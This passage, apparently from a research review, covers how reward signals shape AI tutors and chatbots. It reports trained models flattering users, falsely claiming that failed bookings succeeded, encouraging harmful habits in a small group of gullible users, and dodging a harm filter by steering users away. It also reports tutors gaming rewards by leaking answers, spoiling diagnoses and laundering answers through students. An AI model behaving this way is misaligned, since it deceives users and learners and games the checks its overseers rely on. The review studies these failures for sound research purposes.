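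In the records, students replied to 70% of turns labelled as validating their response, such as "good job", compared with about 98% of follow-up questions. Bora suggests that praise on its own tends to end an exchange, though tutors may also give praise when an exchange is already ending. Either way, the figures don't support the idea that praise alone keeps students talking.

Bora had no live students to test the trained models on, so a second model estimated from the records how much reward each would earn. One appeared to beat the human tutors by 58%, earning an estimated total reward of 41.97 compared with their actual 26.55. But its choices were very similar to theirs. It asked follow-up questions 62% of the time, compared with 73% for the tutors, and gave examples 22% of the time, compared with 14%.

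Bora concluded that the 58% improvement wasn't real. The model strongly favoured moves that were rare in the records for similar situations, where the estimates were least reliable, and it tended to pick the move whose value was most overestimated. As Bora made the model's choices more random, the estimated reward fell steadily to 22.34. Two models that stayed closer to the tutors' habits had estimated rewards of 24.30 and 24.72, slightly below the tutors' own. The project therefore gives no good evidence that training increased even the engagement it rewarded.

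## What does training on users' approval do to a model's honesty?

Unlike CK-12's algorithm, a language model that writes its own replies can tell a student that a wrong answer is right. If students like being told this, training on their approval will make such replies more common. Most of the evidence on the size of this effect comes from chatbots outside education, and the most alarming results come from simulation.

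The problem is usually called sycophancy, which means telling users what pleases them at the expense of accuracy or their interests. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) defines it more narrowly as the tendency to endorse a false belief that the user's prompt reveals. Neither definition covers a tutor agreeing with a student who is right.

### Training on simulated thumbs-ups

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained chatbots on simulated thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback. They started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model with safety training, and had other language models play the users. In each round, the chatbot held a batch of conversations and a simulated user rated its replies from 1 to 10. The researchers treated the best-rated sixteenth of the conversations as thumbs-ups and the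 worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs-downs. They then updated the chatbot with KTO, a relative of DPO that learns from single replies marked good or bad, and repeated the cycle until the ratings stopped rising.

| Conversation | What earned high ratings | What the chatbot learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style talk | Support for a habit such as gambling or smoking | To encourage the habit and leave out its harms |
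| Booking through a tool that always fails | Not admitting the error | To claim that the booking had worked, or to talk the user out of it |
| Advice on trying something risky | A good experience after going ahead | To omit the risks so that the user would go ahead |
| Political questions | Agreement | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

Harmful replies became common within a few rounds and grew more extreme as training went on. Three sizes of Gemma 2, an open model from Google, changed in the same direction.

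The booking conversations are the most like tutoring. The user rates the chatbot before finding out that there is no ticket, much as a student rates a tutor before finding out in an exam that the explanation was wrong. A tutor that can't find the mistake in a student's proof could call the proof correct and get a good rating. The other settings are less like tutoring, since students rarely ask a tutor to approve of something dangerous. The closest parallel is perhaps a student who badly wants to hear that they are ready for the exam.

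### Singling out the users who reward bad advice

At first, every simulated user rewarded the harmful behaviour. That is unrealistic for therapy, where many people would value an uncomfortable truth, so Williams and colleagues split the users into two groups and opened each conversation with a short profile of the user. "Gameable" users, whose profiles suggested that they were gullible or too dependent on the therapist, gave high ratings when the chatbot encouraged a harmful habit. The rest, whose profiles suggested independence, rewarded sound advice. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the chatbot learned to encourage harmful habits in those users while advising the others properly. It did so even when the profiles gave no hint of gullibility.

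The safeguards worked less well than the researchers expected. Mixing standard safety examples into each round had little effect on the therapy conversations, even when the examples made up three-quarters of the training data. Having GPT-4o-mini remove harmful conversations before training often helped, but no version of this filter worked in every setting. In the booking conversations, it stopped the chatbot from lying about the ticket, but the chatbot learned to steer users away from booking instead, which is harder to spot.

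Public tests for sycophancy and toxicity often showed no change after training, and they never did when 2% of users were gameable. Adding the safety examples made some chatbots look safer on these tests without improving their behavior in the therapy conversations. The chatbot's reasoning wasn't much help either. When the researchers had one trained chatbot write out its reasoning before replying, it almost always justified the harmful advice as good for the user.

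Tutoring products also often keep a profile of a student's past mistakes and habits. Training on approval could therefore teach a tutor to correct the students who check its work and agree with those who don't, and this would barely show in an average over all students. This is an inference, because the experiment involved neither tutoring nor real people. Williams and colleagues also acknowledge that some of their settings are unrealistic, such as the booking tool that always fails. Their results show that training can teach a model to find and exploit a small group of users, but not how many real users reward bad advice.

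### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI ran into a milder version of the problem in a real product, ChatGPT. On 24 and 25 April 2025 it released an update to GPT-4o, a model ChatGPT then used, and on 28 April it began withdrawing the update. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions.

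The update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-ups and thumbs-downs. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. It also says that user feedback can favour agreeable replies, which probably amplified the shift. OpenAI's earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback.

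This incident involved real users, but it isn't a controlled comparison, because the same update also changed how the model used memory and added fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI considered it alone. The company calls its explanation an early assessment.

Before the launch, automated tests generally looked good, and users in A/B tests seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy and went ahead because of the positive signals from users. An A/B test that counts thumbs-ups is badly suited to catching a fault caused by training on thumbs-ups, since the fault raises the count. A company that used student ratings both to train a tutor and to compare versions of it would have the same problem.

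OpenAI has since said it will add sycophancy tests to its launch process and block a launch over problems with a model's behaviour even when A/B tests look good. It still considers user feedback useful, because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong.

### Hearts, farewells and longer chats

Meta published a more detailed account of training on approval in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to predict whether a user of the Meta AI chatbot would mark a reply with a heart, which Meta calls a "love" reaction. Users gave hearts to about one reply in a thousand. The researchers combined the heart predictions with reward models for helpfulness and safety, varied only the weight on the heart predictions, and tested each resulting chatbot on at least a million live prompts.

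| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts received | Helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | n/a | 1.53 | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | 1.46 | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | 1.28 | 2.8% |

The 28% rise is small in absolute terms, from about 100 hearts per 100,000 replies to 128. Han and colleagues describe the drops in helpfulness as 4% and 16%, but percentages mean little for a score with no natural zero. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the larger drop, a gap of 0.25, means that raters would prefer the original chatbot's reply roughly 56% of the time.

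The chatbots trained to earn hearts became more cheerful. The one with the higher weight on hearts sometimes kept saying goodbye to a user who was still writing, because people often leave a heart on a farewell. The reward model was also poor at telling factual replies from non-factual ones, so this part of the reward did little to favour true replies over pleasant false ones. Han and colleagues measured helpfulness and safety but didn't report whether the chatbots made more false statements.

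Both heart-trained versions ended about half as many replies with a follow-up question such as "How can I help you further?" Tutors ask a different kind of question to make a student think, but students may be no more likely to leave a heart on a question that asks them to do the work themselves.

Chai Research, whose app lets people chat with fictional characters, had tried other signals two years earlier. In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023) trained reward models on whether users continued the conversation, whether they asked for a different reply, and how many stars they gave. The chatbot, which was not retrained, wrote several replies, usually four, and the app sent the user the highest-scoring one. This made conversations up to 70% longer and raised the share of users still active after 30 days by about 30%. Because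 the method only chooses among replies the unchanged chatbot would write anyway, it has less room than Meta's training to produce new ways of gaming the score.

Chai's users gave the maximum of four stars to 84% of the replies they rated. Choosing replies likely to get four stars had no clear effect on conversation length, while avoiding replies likely to get one star made conversations about 9% longer. This fits OpenAI's remark about thumbs-downs, and tutor developers might also learn more from bad ratings than top ones. Irvine and colleagues didn't measure truthfulness, which matters less for fictional characters.

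Meta's later work on similar characters relied less on users' reactions. In *CharacterFlywheel*, Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026) used trained annotators' preferences as the main reward over 15 versions of a model, and used predicted thumbs-ups only to help select training examples. User reaction data stayed noisy even after extensive filtering, and the researchers consider it an open question how to use such data well in reinforcement learning.

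Annotators' preferences didn't prevent over-optimisation either. On prompts from users, a reward model scored the twelfth version's replies higher than the previous version's 70.7% of the time, but active users' engagement fell by 2.9%. For a tutor, the loss of other skills may be a bigger worry. The seventh version solved 50.5% of the problems in MATH, a standard maths test, compared with 68.0% for the model that Nie and colleagues started from.

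### How strongly do people prefer agreement?

These cases suggest that people reward flattery, but direct evidence that they prefer it is weaker. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, used an LLM judge to assess how much replies agreed with the user in three public datasets of human preferences.

| Collection | Who chose between replies | Preferred reply agreed more | Equally | Less |
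|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Crowdworkers | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% |
| Chatbot Arena | Users of a public website | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% |
| Community Alignment | People in five countries | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% |

The preference for agreement was often strongest when the user was right. Exceptions included Chatbot Arena users' clear preference for replies that went along with invalid moral claims. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the data weaken the simple explanation that human feedback teaches models to flatter.

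A weak preference can still have a large effect after training. With ties excluded, the more agreeable reply won about 59% of the crowdworkers' comparisons, not far below the 62% preference that trained the invented algebra tutor to give the solution almost every time. Bhattacharjee and colleagues didn't train a model on these collections, so the effect is unknown. They also point out that data full of valid claims may teach a model to agree in general. Students are often right, so a tutor's records would contain many such claims.

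### Why students are easy to please with a wrong answer

Whether false agreement pays depends on how often users notice it. Suppose, as an invented example, that students give a thumbs-up to 60% of replies that say they are right and to 40% of replies that correct them. When a student's answer is wrong, an honest tutor gets a thumbs-up 40% of the time. If a share q of students notice a false agreement and withhold the thumbs-up, a tutor that always agrees gets one this often:

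60% × (1 − q)

Agreeing with students' mistakes brings more reward until q, the share of students who notice in time, reaches one third. In a programming course, code that doesn't run would immediately expose many false agreements, so honesty might well bring more reward. When the topic is the causes of a war, or a proof students can't follow, far fewer than a third may notice in time.

Students have trouble recognizing when a tutor's reply is pleasing but wrong, because that takes the knowledge they came to learn. Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *Sycophancy is an Educational Safety Risk*, describe tutoring as a setting with high trust and low verification.

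### Tutor models under pressure

Kasneci and Kasneci built a benchmark, EduFrameTrap, to test whether a tutor keeps correcting a student who pushes back. It uses 360 misconceptions from six subjects, including maths, physics and economics. A scripted student states a misconception, the tutor replies, the student presses for agreement, and the tutor replies again. Two LLM judges label the second reply. In the main results, 14.1% of 4,529 replies from GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 were sycophantic.

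| How the student pressed for agreement | GPT-5.2 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Used advanced jargon that doesn't fit the lesson | 7.7% | 17.9% |
| Cited notes or a teacher | 16.8% | 15.3% |
| Asked not to hear that they were wrong | 18.1% | 8.9% |

The two models had nearly the same overall rate but gave way to different kinds of pressure, so a developer couldn't tell from a single score what to fix.

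The overall rate of sycophancy is very uncertain. The two judges disagreed on 11.7% of replies, and Kasneci and Kasneci settled those 530 cases themselves, labelling 520 sycophantic. One judge had therefore passed more than four-fifths of the replies counted as sycophantic. Based on the reported totals, both judges flagged only about 2.5% of replies. But when the researchers reread 98 replies on which the judges had agreed, they found 10 sycophantic ones that both had passed. If that sample is typical, the true rate is about 23%.

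GPT-5.2 was also one of the judges, and it flagged none of its own replies. It missed most of Claude's sycophantic replies too, so general leniency may explain this better than favouritism. Judging is difficult largely because gently correcting a student and politely giving in can look alike. The benchmark also has no comparison in which the student doesn't press for agreement, so some of the failures may be ordinary mistakes rather than sycophancy.

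A student can get a worse answer just by mentioning a wrong one. In *Check My Work?*, Arvin (2025) gave five OpenAI models 14,042 multiple-choice questions, with or without a remark such as "Is it" followed by one of the options. Without a remark, the smallest model, GPT-4.1-nano, answered 68% correctly. Its accuracy rose by up to 15 percentage points, to about 83%, when the student mentioned the right answer, and fell by up to 15, to about 53%, when the student mentioned a wrong one.

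Larger models were less easily swayed. The gap between the best and worst cases was about 8 points for GPT-4o, compared with 30 for GPT-4.1-nano. Newer models weren't always steadier, as GPT-4.1 was more easily swayed than the older GPT-4o. All five models are now old, and Arvin had them reply with a single letter and no working, so the figures may not apply to a current tutor that works through the problem first.

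Both studies found sycophancy in models that students might use, but neither varied how the models were trained, so they don't show that student ratings caused it. Sycophancy has other possible sources. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that putting a one-paragraph profile of the user before the question raised inappropriate agreement by an average of 7 percentage points across 14 models, without any further training. To isolate the effect of ratings, a developer could train two copies of a tutor that differ only in whether student ratings count towards the reward, then give both a test like EduFrameTrap.

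### Encouragement without false agreement

A tutor may have good reason to soften its corrections. Kasneci and Kasneci acknowledge that strong correction can make some learners less persistent, and that feedback can harm performance depending on how a teacher delivers it. They also accept that following a teacher's notation or conventions can be appropriate. On this view, a tutor that reassures an anxious student may be teaching well, and a benchmark that counts reassurance as failure would discourage tact.

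They say a tutor should be "kind-but-correct": it can be warm, cautious and polite as long as it still corrects the misconception. If a student expands 3(x − 4) as 3x − 4, a kind-but-correct tutor might reply, "You've multiplied the x correctly, and the next step catches a lot of people. What should happen to the 4?" A sycophantic one might reply, "Great work, that's a good way to expand it." Students might like both replies, but only the first gives them a reason to look at the mistake.

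*Position* (2026), an essay on designing language models for people's well-being, argues that rewarding affirmation teaches models to confuse empathic support with endorsement of a belief. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested a related risk in automated feedback by asking Claude Opus to write grading rubrics for values such as supportiveness, without mentioning sycophancy. The supportiveness rubric rewarded replies that "validate their views" and penalised those that "challenge the user's position".

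The researchers then trained copies of a small Llama model on rubrics for 20 such values, and others on rubrics for the opposite of each value. Inappropriate agreement averaged 39.9% in the first group and 36.9% in the second. For supportiveness, the difference was 6 percentage points. These effects are modest, and the researchers had picked values likely to produce them. With 20 randomly chosen values, the differences went in both directions.

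A developer could score warmth and correctness separately, and give no credit for warmth when a reply leaves the student's mistake uncorrected. Han and colleagues similarly propose rewarding predicted hearts only when the helpfulness score is already high. In their experiment, training mixed the two goals, so the chatbot could make up for being less helpful by being more lovable.

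## What does a tutor learn when it is rewarded for students' correct answers?

A tutor rewarded for students' correct answers can earn the reward by supplying the answers itself, because an answer checker marks them the same way whoever did the work. Flattery doesn't affect the checker, though, so the tutor gains nothing by telling a student that a wrong answer is right, as it might if it were rewarded for the student's approval.

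### Better practice scores, worse exam scores

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani et al., 2024) reports a field experiment with nearly a thousand students at a Turkish high school. Each class had four 90-minute maths sessions. In each session, a teacher reviewed a topic, students worked through practice problems, and then they took a closed-book exam whose questions each closely matched a practice problem.

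The classes differed only in the help available during practice. The control classes had their textbooks and notes. A second group of classes also had GPT Base, a chat tool much like ChatGPT, and a third had GPT Tutor. Both tools ran on GPT-4, but GPT Tutor had instructions to give hints and withhold the full solution. Its instructions also contained the correct solution to each problem, the mistakes students commonly make, and teachers' advice on responding to them.

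The scores below are out of 100 and come from the working paper *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*. The score for each of the two AI groups is the control group's average plus the estimated effect of the tool.

| Help during practice | Practice score | Exam score, without help |
|---|---|---|
| Textbooks and notes | 28.4 | 32.1 |
| GPT Base | 42.1 | 26.7 |
| GPT Tutor | 64.5 | 31.7 |

GPT Base raised practice scores by 48% but lowered exam scores by 17%. GPT Tutor raised practice scores by 127%, or 36 points, but made no significant difference to the exam an hour later. The estimate is precise enough to rule out an exam benefit of more than about 2 points.

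The main reason seems to be that students copied answers. Students using GPT Base most often just asked for the answer, and GPT Base got it right only 51% of the time. Its arithmetic errors lowered practice scores about as much as its reasoning errors did, although students who were following the steps should have caught more of the arithmetic errors. The reasoning errors also had no detectable effect on scores on the matching exam questions, which suggests that students absorbed neither the faulty methods nor the sound ones. Students with GPT Base did not realize they had learned less than the control group, and students with GPT Tutor thought they had done better on the exam.

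Bastani and colleagues didn't train either tool on practice scores, but their figures show that such a reward would rank GPT Base well above textbooks and notes, whereas the exam ranked it below them. The reward would also rank GPT Tutor above GPT Base, as the exam did, but much of that gap comes from GPT Base's mistakes. Under the researchers' model, GPT Base would raise practice scores by about 36 points on a problem it never got wrong, compared with 34 for GPT Tutor. Current language models make far fewer mistakes in school maths than GPT-4 did, so practice scores would now be even less useful for distinguishing a tutor that gives answers from one that guides students.

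### Rewarding success on the same problem

Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues trained a tutor, which later papers call TutorRL, with a reward for students' correct answers. Unlike CK-12's system, TutorRL writes its own messages, so it can write out the solution.

Training starts with a maths problem that the simulated student, a small Llama model, solves without help between 1% and 60% of the time. The tutor is a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up a language model. The two talk for up to 16 turns. The student then attempts the same problem several times with the whole conversation still in view, and the share of correct attempts is the solve rate. Meanwhile, an LLM judge checks the conversation twice for leaked answers and twice for unhelpful teaching. The conversation passes only if all four verdicts are favourable. The reward is

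reward = solve rate − λ × (1 if any verdict is unfavourable, otherwise 0)

where λ is the size of the penalty.

An invented example shows why λ is hard to set. Suppose the student solves a problem 90% of the time after the tutor tells it the answer and 60% of the time after guidance. If the judge detects every leak, telling earns 0.9 − λ and guiding earns 0.6, so the tutor does better by guiding once λ exceeds 0.3. If the judge detects only half of the leaks, λ has to exceed 0.6. On a harder problem, where the student succeeds only 20% of the time after guidance, the thresholds rise to 0.7 and 1.4. A single λ has to cover all these cases, but if it is very high, the tutor's safest course is to offer very little help, because the judge will sometimes reject good teaching.

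Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues trained a separate tutor at each of several penalties and tested them on 500 new problems, using a judge from a different model family:

| Penalty λ | Rise in solve rate, in points | Dialogues that gave the solution away |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 11.3 | 29.3% |
| 0 | 36.2 | 89.5% |
| 0.5 | 30.9 | 25.1% |
| 0.75 | 25.3 | 10.6% |
| 1.0 | 24.7 | 18.4% |
| 1.25 | 29.1 | 15.1% |
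| 1.5 | 21.2 | 5.4% |

Raising the penalty from 0 to 0.5 reduced leakage by about 64 points and the solve rate by about 5. Raising it further to 1.5 reduced leakage by another 20 points and the solve rate by nearly 10 more. The trend isn't smooth, since the tutor trained at 1.0 leaked more than the one trained at 0.75 and helped slightly less, so chance differences between training runs probably explain some of the pattern.

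At low penalties, tutors also found ways to leak the answer without stating it. For example, they asked the student "2+3=?" when the solution was 5. This is phrased as a guiding question, but it leaves the student only two numbers to add.

A tutor can also avoid leaking answers by teaching very little. When the researchers removed the solve rate from the reward, leakage fell to 3.4%, but the gain in solve rate also shrank to 7.6 points. Google's LearnLM 2.0 Flash leaked in 0.9% of dialogues and raised the solve rate by only 4.3 points. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues suspect that penalising leaks too heavily caused this.

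These figures can't show which penalty is best for learning. When a conversation contains the answer, the solve rate afterwards mostly measures whether the student can find it again. Part of the 36.2 points at λ = 0 therefore isn't useful learning, and losing it may not harm the student. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues acknowledge that a proper measure would test, after a delay, whether the student can apply what it learned to other situations.

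A penalty can also fail to reduce leaks. Wang and colleagues tried subtracting points when their science tutor used a key term that the child hadn't used. With the penalty, the tutor leaked a key term in 7 of 30 test conversations, compared with 4 without it. It guided the simulated child to the idea in 13 conversations, compared with 19 without the penalty. They suggest that the penalty suppressed scientific vocabulary the tutor needed for its hints and conflicted with the reward for lively language. In a test this small, both differences could easily be chance, but there is no sign that the penalty helped. The penalty also wouldn't catch a tutor that explained photosynthesis fully without using the word.

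### Spoiled diagnoses

*ClinTutor-R1* (He, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar problem with a tutor trained for simulated hospital ward rounds, in which a senior doctor questions trainees about a patient. Early experiments used general rewards for educational quality. The paper describes two ways the tutor gamed these rewards but doesn't say how often it did so.

When the reward emphasised whether the trainees eventually reached the correct diagnosis, the tutor learned to reveal it early, a behaviour called the "spoiler shortcut". The trainees then had less reason to examine the evidence or discuss what remained uncertain, which are the main purposes of a ward round.

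The second came from rewarding friendliness. The tutor became so agreeable that it sometimes softened or skipped its correction when a trainee drew a dangerous conclusion. He and colleagues call this sycophantic safety avoidance. Chatbots trained on users' approval tend to behave this way too, but here the behaviour came from a score for pleasant dialogue, without any user ratings.

The final version replaces the general reward with a rubric applied by an LLM judge. The judge scores the reply's structure, its analysis of each trainee's thinking, and its clinical accuracy and safety. No criterion gives credit when the group reaches the diagnosis, which removes the tutor's main incentive to reveal it. One criterion rewards asking an open question instead of making a statement or giving an answer.

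The rubric also has a safety veto. If a reply gets a negative score for factual accuracy, patient safety or the required format, its reward is −15 instead of the usual sum of the scores. This prevents high teaching scores from offsetting a dangerous error. The veto applied to between 8% and 12% of replies early in training and to fewer than 2% later.

To test the veto, He and colleagues trained a version without it. On a scale of 1 to 10, its score for professionalism and safety fell from 8.26 to 6.92 on one set of cases and from 8.53 to 7.15 on another, while its score for teaching strategy hardly changed (8.33 to 8.30, and 8.41 to 8.40). A developer who looked only at the teaching score would have missed this drop. A language model judged the behaviour in simulation, so the scores don't measure whether trainees learned to practise medicine more safely.

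The veto does not penalize a tutor for revealing a correct diagnosis, because such a response is still accurate, safe and properly formatted. The tutor loses points only under the ordinary criteria.

### Testing on a new problem with the tutor's words hidden

TutorRL's penalty was necessary because its test rewarded the tutor for telling students the answer. Macina and colleagues, some of whom had worked on TutorRL, tried to fix the test itself in a later tutor called EDUARDO.

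EDUARDO's student takes the test on a new problem. The researchers had Gemini 3.1 Pro, a Google model, rewrite each practice problem with different numbers or a different story but the same method of solution. They kept a rewritten problem only if Gemini, starting afresh, got the intended answer and the simulated student found the new problem about as hard as the old one. This gave 8,671 pairs, including this one:

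- Practice: m is a root of x² − 2x − 7 = 0. Find m² − 2m + 1. (Answer: 8)
- Test: r is a root of x² − 5x − 4 = 0. Find r² − 5r + 10. (Answer: 14)

During the test, the training environment also replaces each tutor message with "(hidden)" and leaves the student's messages unchanged. The tutor can therefore raise the score only by getting the student to write something reusable on the new test problem. If the student wrote "m is a root, so m² − 2m = 7, and adding 1 gives 8", that line is still there, and the same reasoning solves the test problem. A tutor message announcing that the answer was 8 would be hidden, and 8 would not help on the test problem anyway.

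The student attempts the test problem 16 times before any tutoring and 16 times after the dialogue. If the share of correct attempts rises, the learning gain is

gain = (share after − share before) / (1 − share before)

and if it doesn't rise, the gain is simply the share after minus the share before. Education researchers call the first formula the normalised gain, and it measures how much of the possible improvement the student achieved. A student who goes from 4 correct attempts to 10 has a gain of (0.625 − 0.25) / 0.75 = 0.5. A student who goes from 12 to 14 also has a gain of 0.5, because 4 more correct attempts were possible and the student achieved 2 of them. Without this adjustment, the tutor would earn little on problems the student could already nearly solve.

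### Two gates

Macina and colleagues combined the new test with two pass-fail gates. A language model reads each conversation and decides each gate by a majority of three votes.

A conversation fails the first gate, correctness, if the tutor makes a false statement, rejects a correct step, confirms a wrong one, or never addresses a student's mistake.

The second is for handing over the solution. The tutor fails if it states the answer before the student does, names the key method before the student has attempted anything, or lays out the whole path and leaves only arithmetic. A hint phrased as a question can also fail, as "What do you get when you factor out x?" does if factoring out x was the step the student needed to think of. TutorRL's "2+3=?" would presumably fail too.

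The complete rule is:

| Conversation | Reward |
|---|---|
| Passes both gates, positive gain | Gain × length discount |
| Passes both gates, no gain or a loss | Gain |
| Fails either gate | −0.2 |

The length discount discourages lectures and long hidden reasoning. It starts when a message exceeds 150 tokens (short chunks of text, often a word or less), and a 300-token message has a factor of one half. The discount weights each message by its length so that a tutor can't offset one long lecture with a string of short, empty messages.

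The researchers added some of these rules after they saw tutors game the reward during development. In what they call answer-echo laundering, the tutor told the student the answer and asked the student to repeat it, so that the answer remained in the student's own words. The correctness gate now also fails a tutor that dictates what the student should say. In other runs, the tutor sent messages with no content and was rewarded for the gain that the student made by working alone, so the gate also fails a tutor that never engages with the problem.

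### Why a better test did not stop telling

To find out what each part contributed, Macina and colleagues trained versions of a 4-billion-parameter tutor with one part missing. They then tested all of them on 494 new problems, with the tutor's words hidden and a new problem as the test:

| Version | Learning gain | Solution handed over | Preferred to a human tutor's reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full recipe | 0.25 | 31% | 78% |
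| Without the gates | 0.23 | 61% | 65% |
| Trained with the practice problem as the test | 0.23 | 47% | 56% |
| Trained with the tutor's words visible | 0.24 | 13% (unreliable) | 65% |

The last column uses a separate reward model for teaching quality to compare single replies with those of the crowd workers in the MathDial dialogues.

The learning gain is nearly the same in every row, and each figure has a margin of error of about 0.04. The tutor without gates gave away the solution twice as often as the full version, yet its simulated students did about as well on the new problem. According to Macina and colleagues, the simulated student gains about 0.24 whether it works out the answer or copies it.

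That explains why the better test wasn't enough. Like GRPO, EDUARDO's training method compares each conversation with the average for its group. Suppose that in a group of 16, the tutor gives the answer in eight conversations and guides the student in the other eight, and all 16 produce a gain of 0.24. No conversation is above average, so the reward doesn't push the tutor to give answers more or less often. The new test removed the advantage that giving answers had under TutorRL's test but added no penalty, so the model keeps its existing habit of giving them.

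The gates add a penalty for telling. In the same group, the eight conversations with telling would now earn −0.2 and the other eight 0.24, for an average of 0.02. The guiding conversations are 0.22 above the average and the telling ones 0.22 below it, so training shifts the tutor towards guiding. The third row shows that the better test is still useful. That version had both gates, but its training test reused the practice problem, so an answer in the student's own words had some value. The tutor handed over the solution in 47% of dialogues, compared with 31% when the reward for learning didn't conflict with the gates. Avoiding this conflict also let Macina and colleagues use the same penalty of −0.2 for models of four different sizes, without balancing it against the learning gain each time.

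The 13% leakage rate in the fourth row is probably too low. In that version, 27% of the tutor's messages reached the student empty, and so couldn't leak anything, because its hidden reasoning had used up the allowance. In addition, 40% of the dialogues ended early. The 17% rate for the untrained 4-billion-parameter model is even less reliable, as 70% of its messages were empty. We therefore can't tell how much the full recipe reduced leakage at this size, only that the version with gates leaked much less than the one without.

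Results at other model sizes were mixed. The 14-billion-parameter model gave away the solution in 98% of dialogues before training and 32% after. For the 27-billion-parameter model, the rate stayed at 9%, while its learning gain rose from 0.22 to 0.29. Gemini 3.1 Pro, without this training, gave away the solution in about 5% of dialogues.

Leakage rates from different studies aren't comparable, because they depend on what counts as a leak. Macina and colleagues found that a TutorRL model gave away the solution in 83% of dialogues, far above any rate in the earlier paper for a tutor trained with a penalty. The rate for the Qwen model that TutorRL started from also rose, from 29% in the earlier paper to 93% in theirs, so most of the change probably comes from stricter rules, such as the one against naming the method too soon.

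The comparison has larger limitations. Macina and colleagues trained each version only once, from one random starting point and at one model size, so another run might change the leakage figures noticeably. The training covered only maths and used the same simulated student for every version, a frozen Llama model, with no human learners.

Using a simulated student may even have caused this result. A language model that has copied a worked solution into its own message can reread it during the test and imitate the method, which a student in a closed-book exam can't do. In the Turkish classrooms, students who could get answers from GPT Base did worse on matching exam questions than students who couldn't. If EDUARDO's simulated student had lost as much by copying, telling it the answer would have lowered the learning gain, and the new test might have discouraged telling without any gates.

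### Blocking the answer before it arrives

Blocking messages that contain the answer also removes the reward for giving it away, while keeping the original problem as the test. *Sherpa* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) checks every tutor message for the final answer before the simulated student receives it. If the answer is there, the student never sees the message, and the tutor gets a scripted reply such as "Don't directly show me the answer."

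A blocked message receives a reward of zero rather than a penalty. The training method compares each message with those at the same point in other conversations about the same problem, so zero is below average whenever the other conversations helped the student. This discourages the tutor from telling students the answer, without anyone having to choose the size of a penalty.

Sherpa's simulated students also require particular kinds of help. One requires the tutor to diagnose its latest mistake, and another requires the problem to be broken into steps. The system blocks help of the wrong kind as well. Students solved 69.0% of the problems after conversations with the trained tutor, 48.6% after conversations with the same model before training, and 36% with no tutor. Human judges preferred the trained tutor in 79.6% of comparisons.

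Some of the rise in solve rate must come from learning which messages students respond to, but not all of it, because even students with no preference did better with this tutor (76.2%) than with one trained only on students like them (63.1%). A more serious problem is that the check looks only for the final answer. The tutor could work through everything except the last line, and the student is then tested on the same problem with those steps in view. Xu and colleagues deliberately allow worked steps and partial solutions to avoid punishing legitimate help, and students sometimes need to see a step demonstrated. However, this means the 69.0% doesn't measure whether a student could solve a similar problem alone.

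The chess tutor in *StudentSim* was rewarded partly for the quality of the move that a simulated student chose after reading its guidance. Naming the best move would raise that part of the reward even if the student didn't understand why the move was good.

### The move that training removed

EDUARDO's reward doesn't mention any teaching technique apart from the behaviour the gates forbid, so changes in how the tutor teaches show what the reward favours. Macina and colleagues had Gemini classify the tutor's moves in 100 simulated continuations of real tutoring sessions, before and after training:

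| Tutor's move | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Asking guiding questions | 23.2% | 41.4% |
| Asking the student to justify an answer | 9.0% | 21.8% |
| Explaining | 18.5% | 3.9% |
| Supplying answers | 15.5% | 2.2% |
| Affirming or encouraging | 1.7% | 2.0% |

The gates were meant to make the tutor explain less and supply fewer answers, and it did both. The rise in requests for justification is more interesting, because the tutor could have replaced its explanations with hints or analogies. Asking for reasons gets the student to write reasoning in its own messages, the only part of the conversation carried into the test. In one session, the tutor asked for the key difference between two number sequences, and the student explained that one adds two each time while the other multiplies by two. In the same situation, the untrained model gave that explanation itself and told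 the student which option to click.

The tutor's rate of assigning independent work fell to 0.0%. Human tutors gradually withdraw support as a student improves, for example by saying "try the next one without me", a practice researchers call fading. Macina and colleagues explain that fading brings benefits over several problems, whereas each of EDUARDO's training conversations covers one problem and ends with a test. A tutor that stops helping therefore gets no reward for what the student can do the following week. Its reward may even fall, because a student working alone can make mistakes in its messages that are still visible during the test.

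A student whose tutor always has another question ready gets little practice at deciding what to ask, and may struggle to start a problem without prompting. The learning gain doesn't measure this difficulty because the test comes right after the conversation. This isn't reward hacking in the usual sense, since the tutor didn't find a trick and each of its questions may be good. Training on a series of problems, with less help allowed on each successive one, might restore independent work. The simulated student would have to carry over what it learned from one problem to the next, though, and EDUARDO's frozen student keeps only the text it is currently given.

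## Can the automated judge and the simulated student be gamed?

EDUARDO's reward came from two other language models, one that judged each conversation and one that simulated the student. A tutor trained this way can raise its score by writing what the judge overrates, or by giving help that works on the simulated student but wouldn't work on a real one.

### How a rubric becomes a reward

The maths tutor in *PEARL* gets its reward from a judge that reads the whole dialogue, a reference solution, and a record of what the simulated student knows. The judge scores eight dimensions. Three content dimensions cover whether the tutor is accurate, avoids giving the answer away too early, and takes the problem to a proper conclusion. Four teaching dimensions cover whether it keeps explanations short and clear, leaves the thinking to the student, gets the student to check and explain their reasoning,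 and adapts when the student is stuck. The eighth dimension is emotional support.

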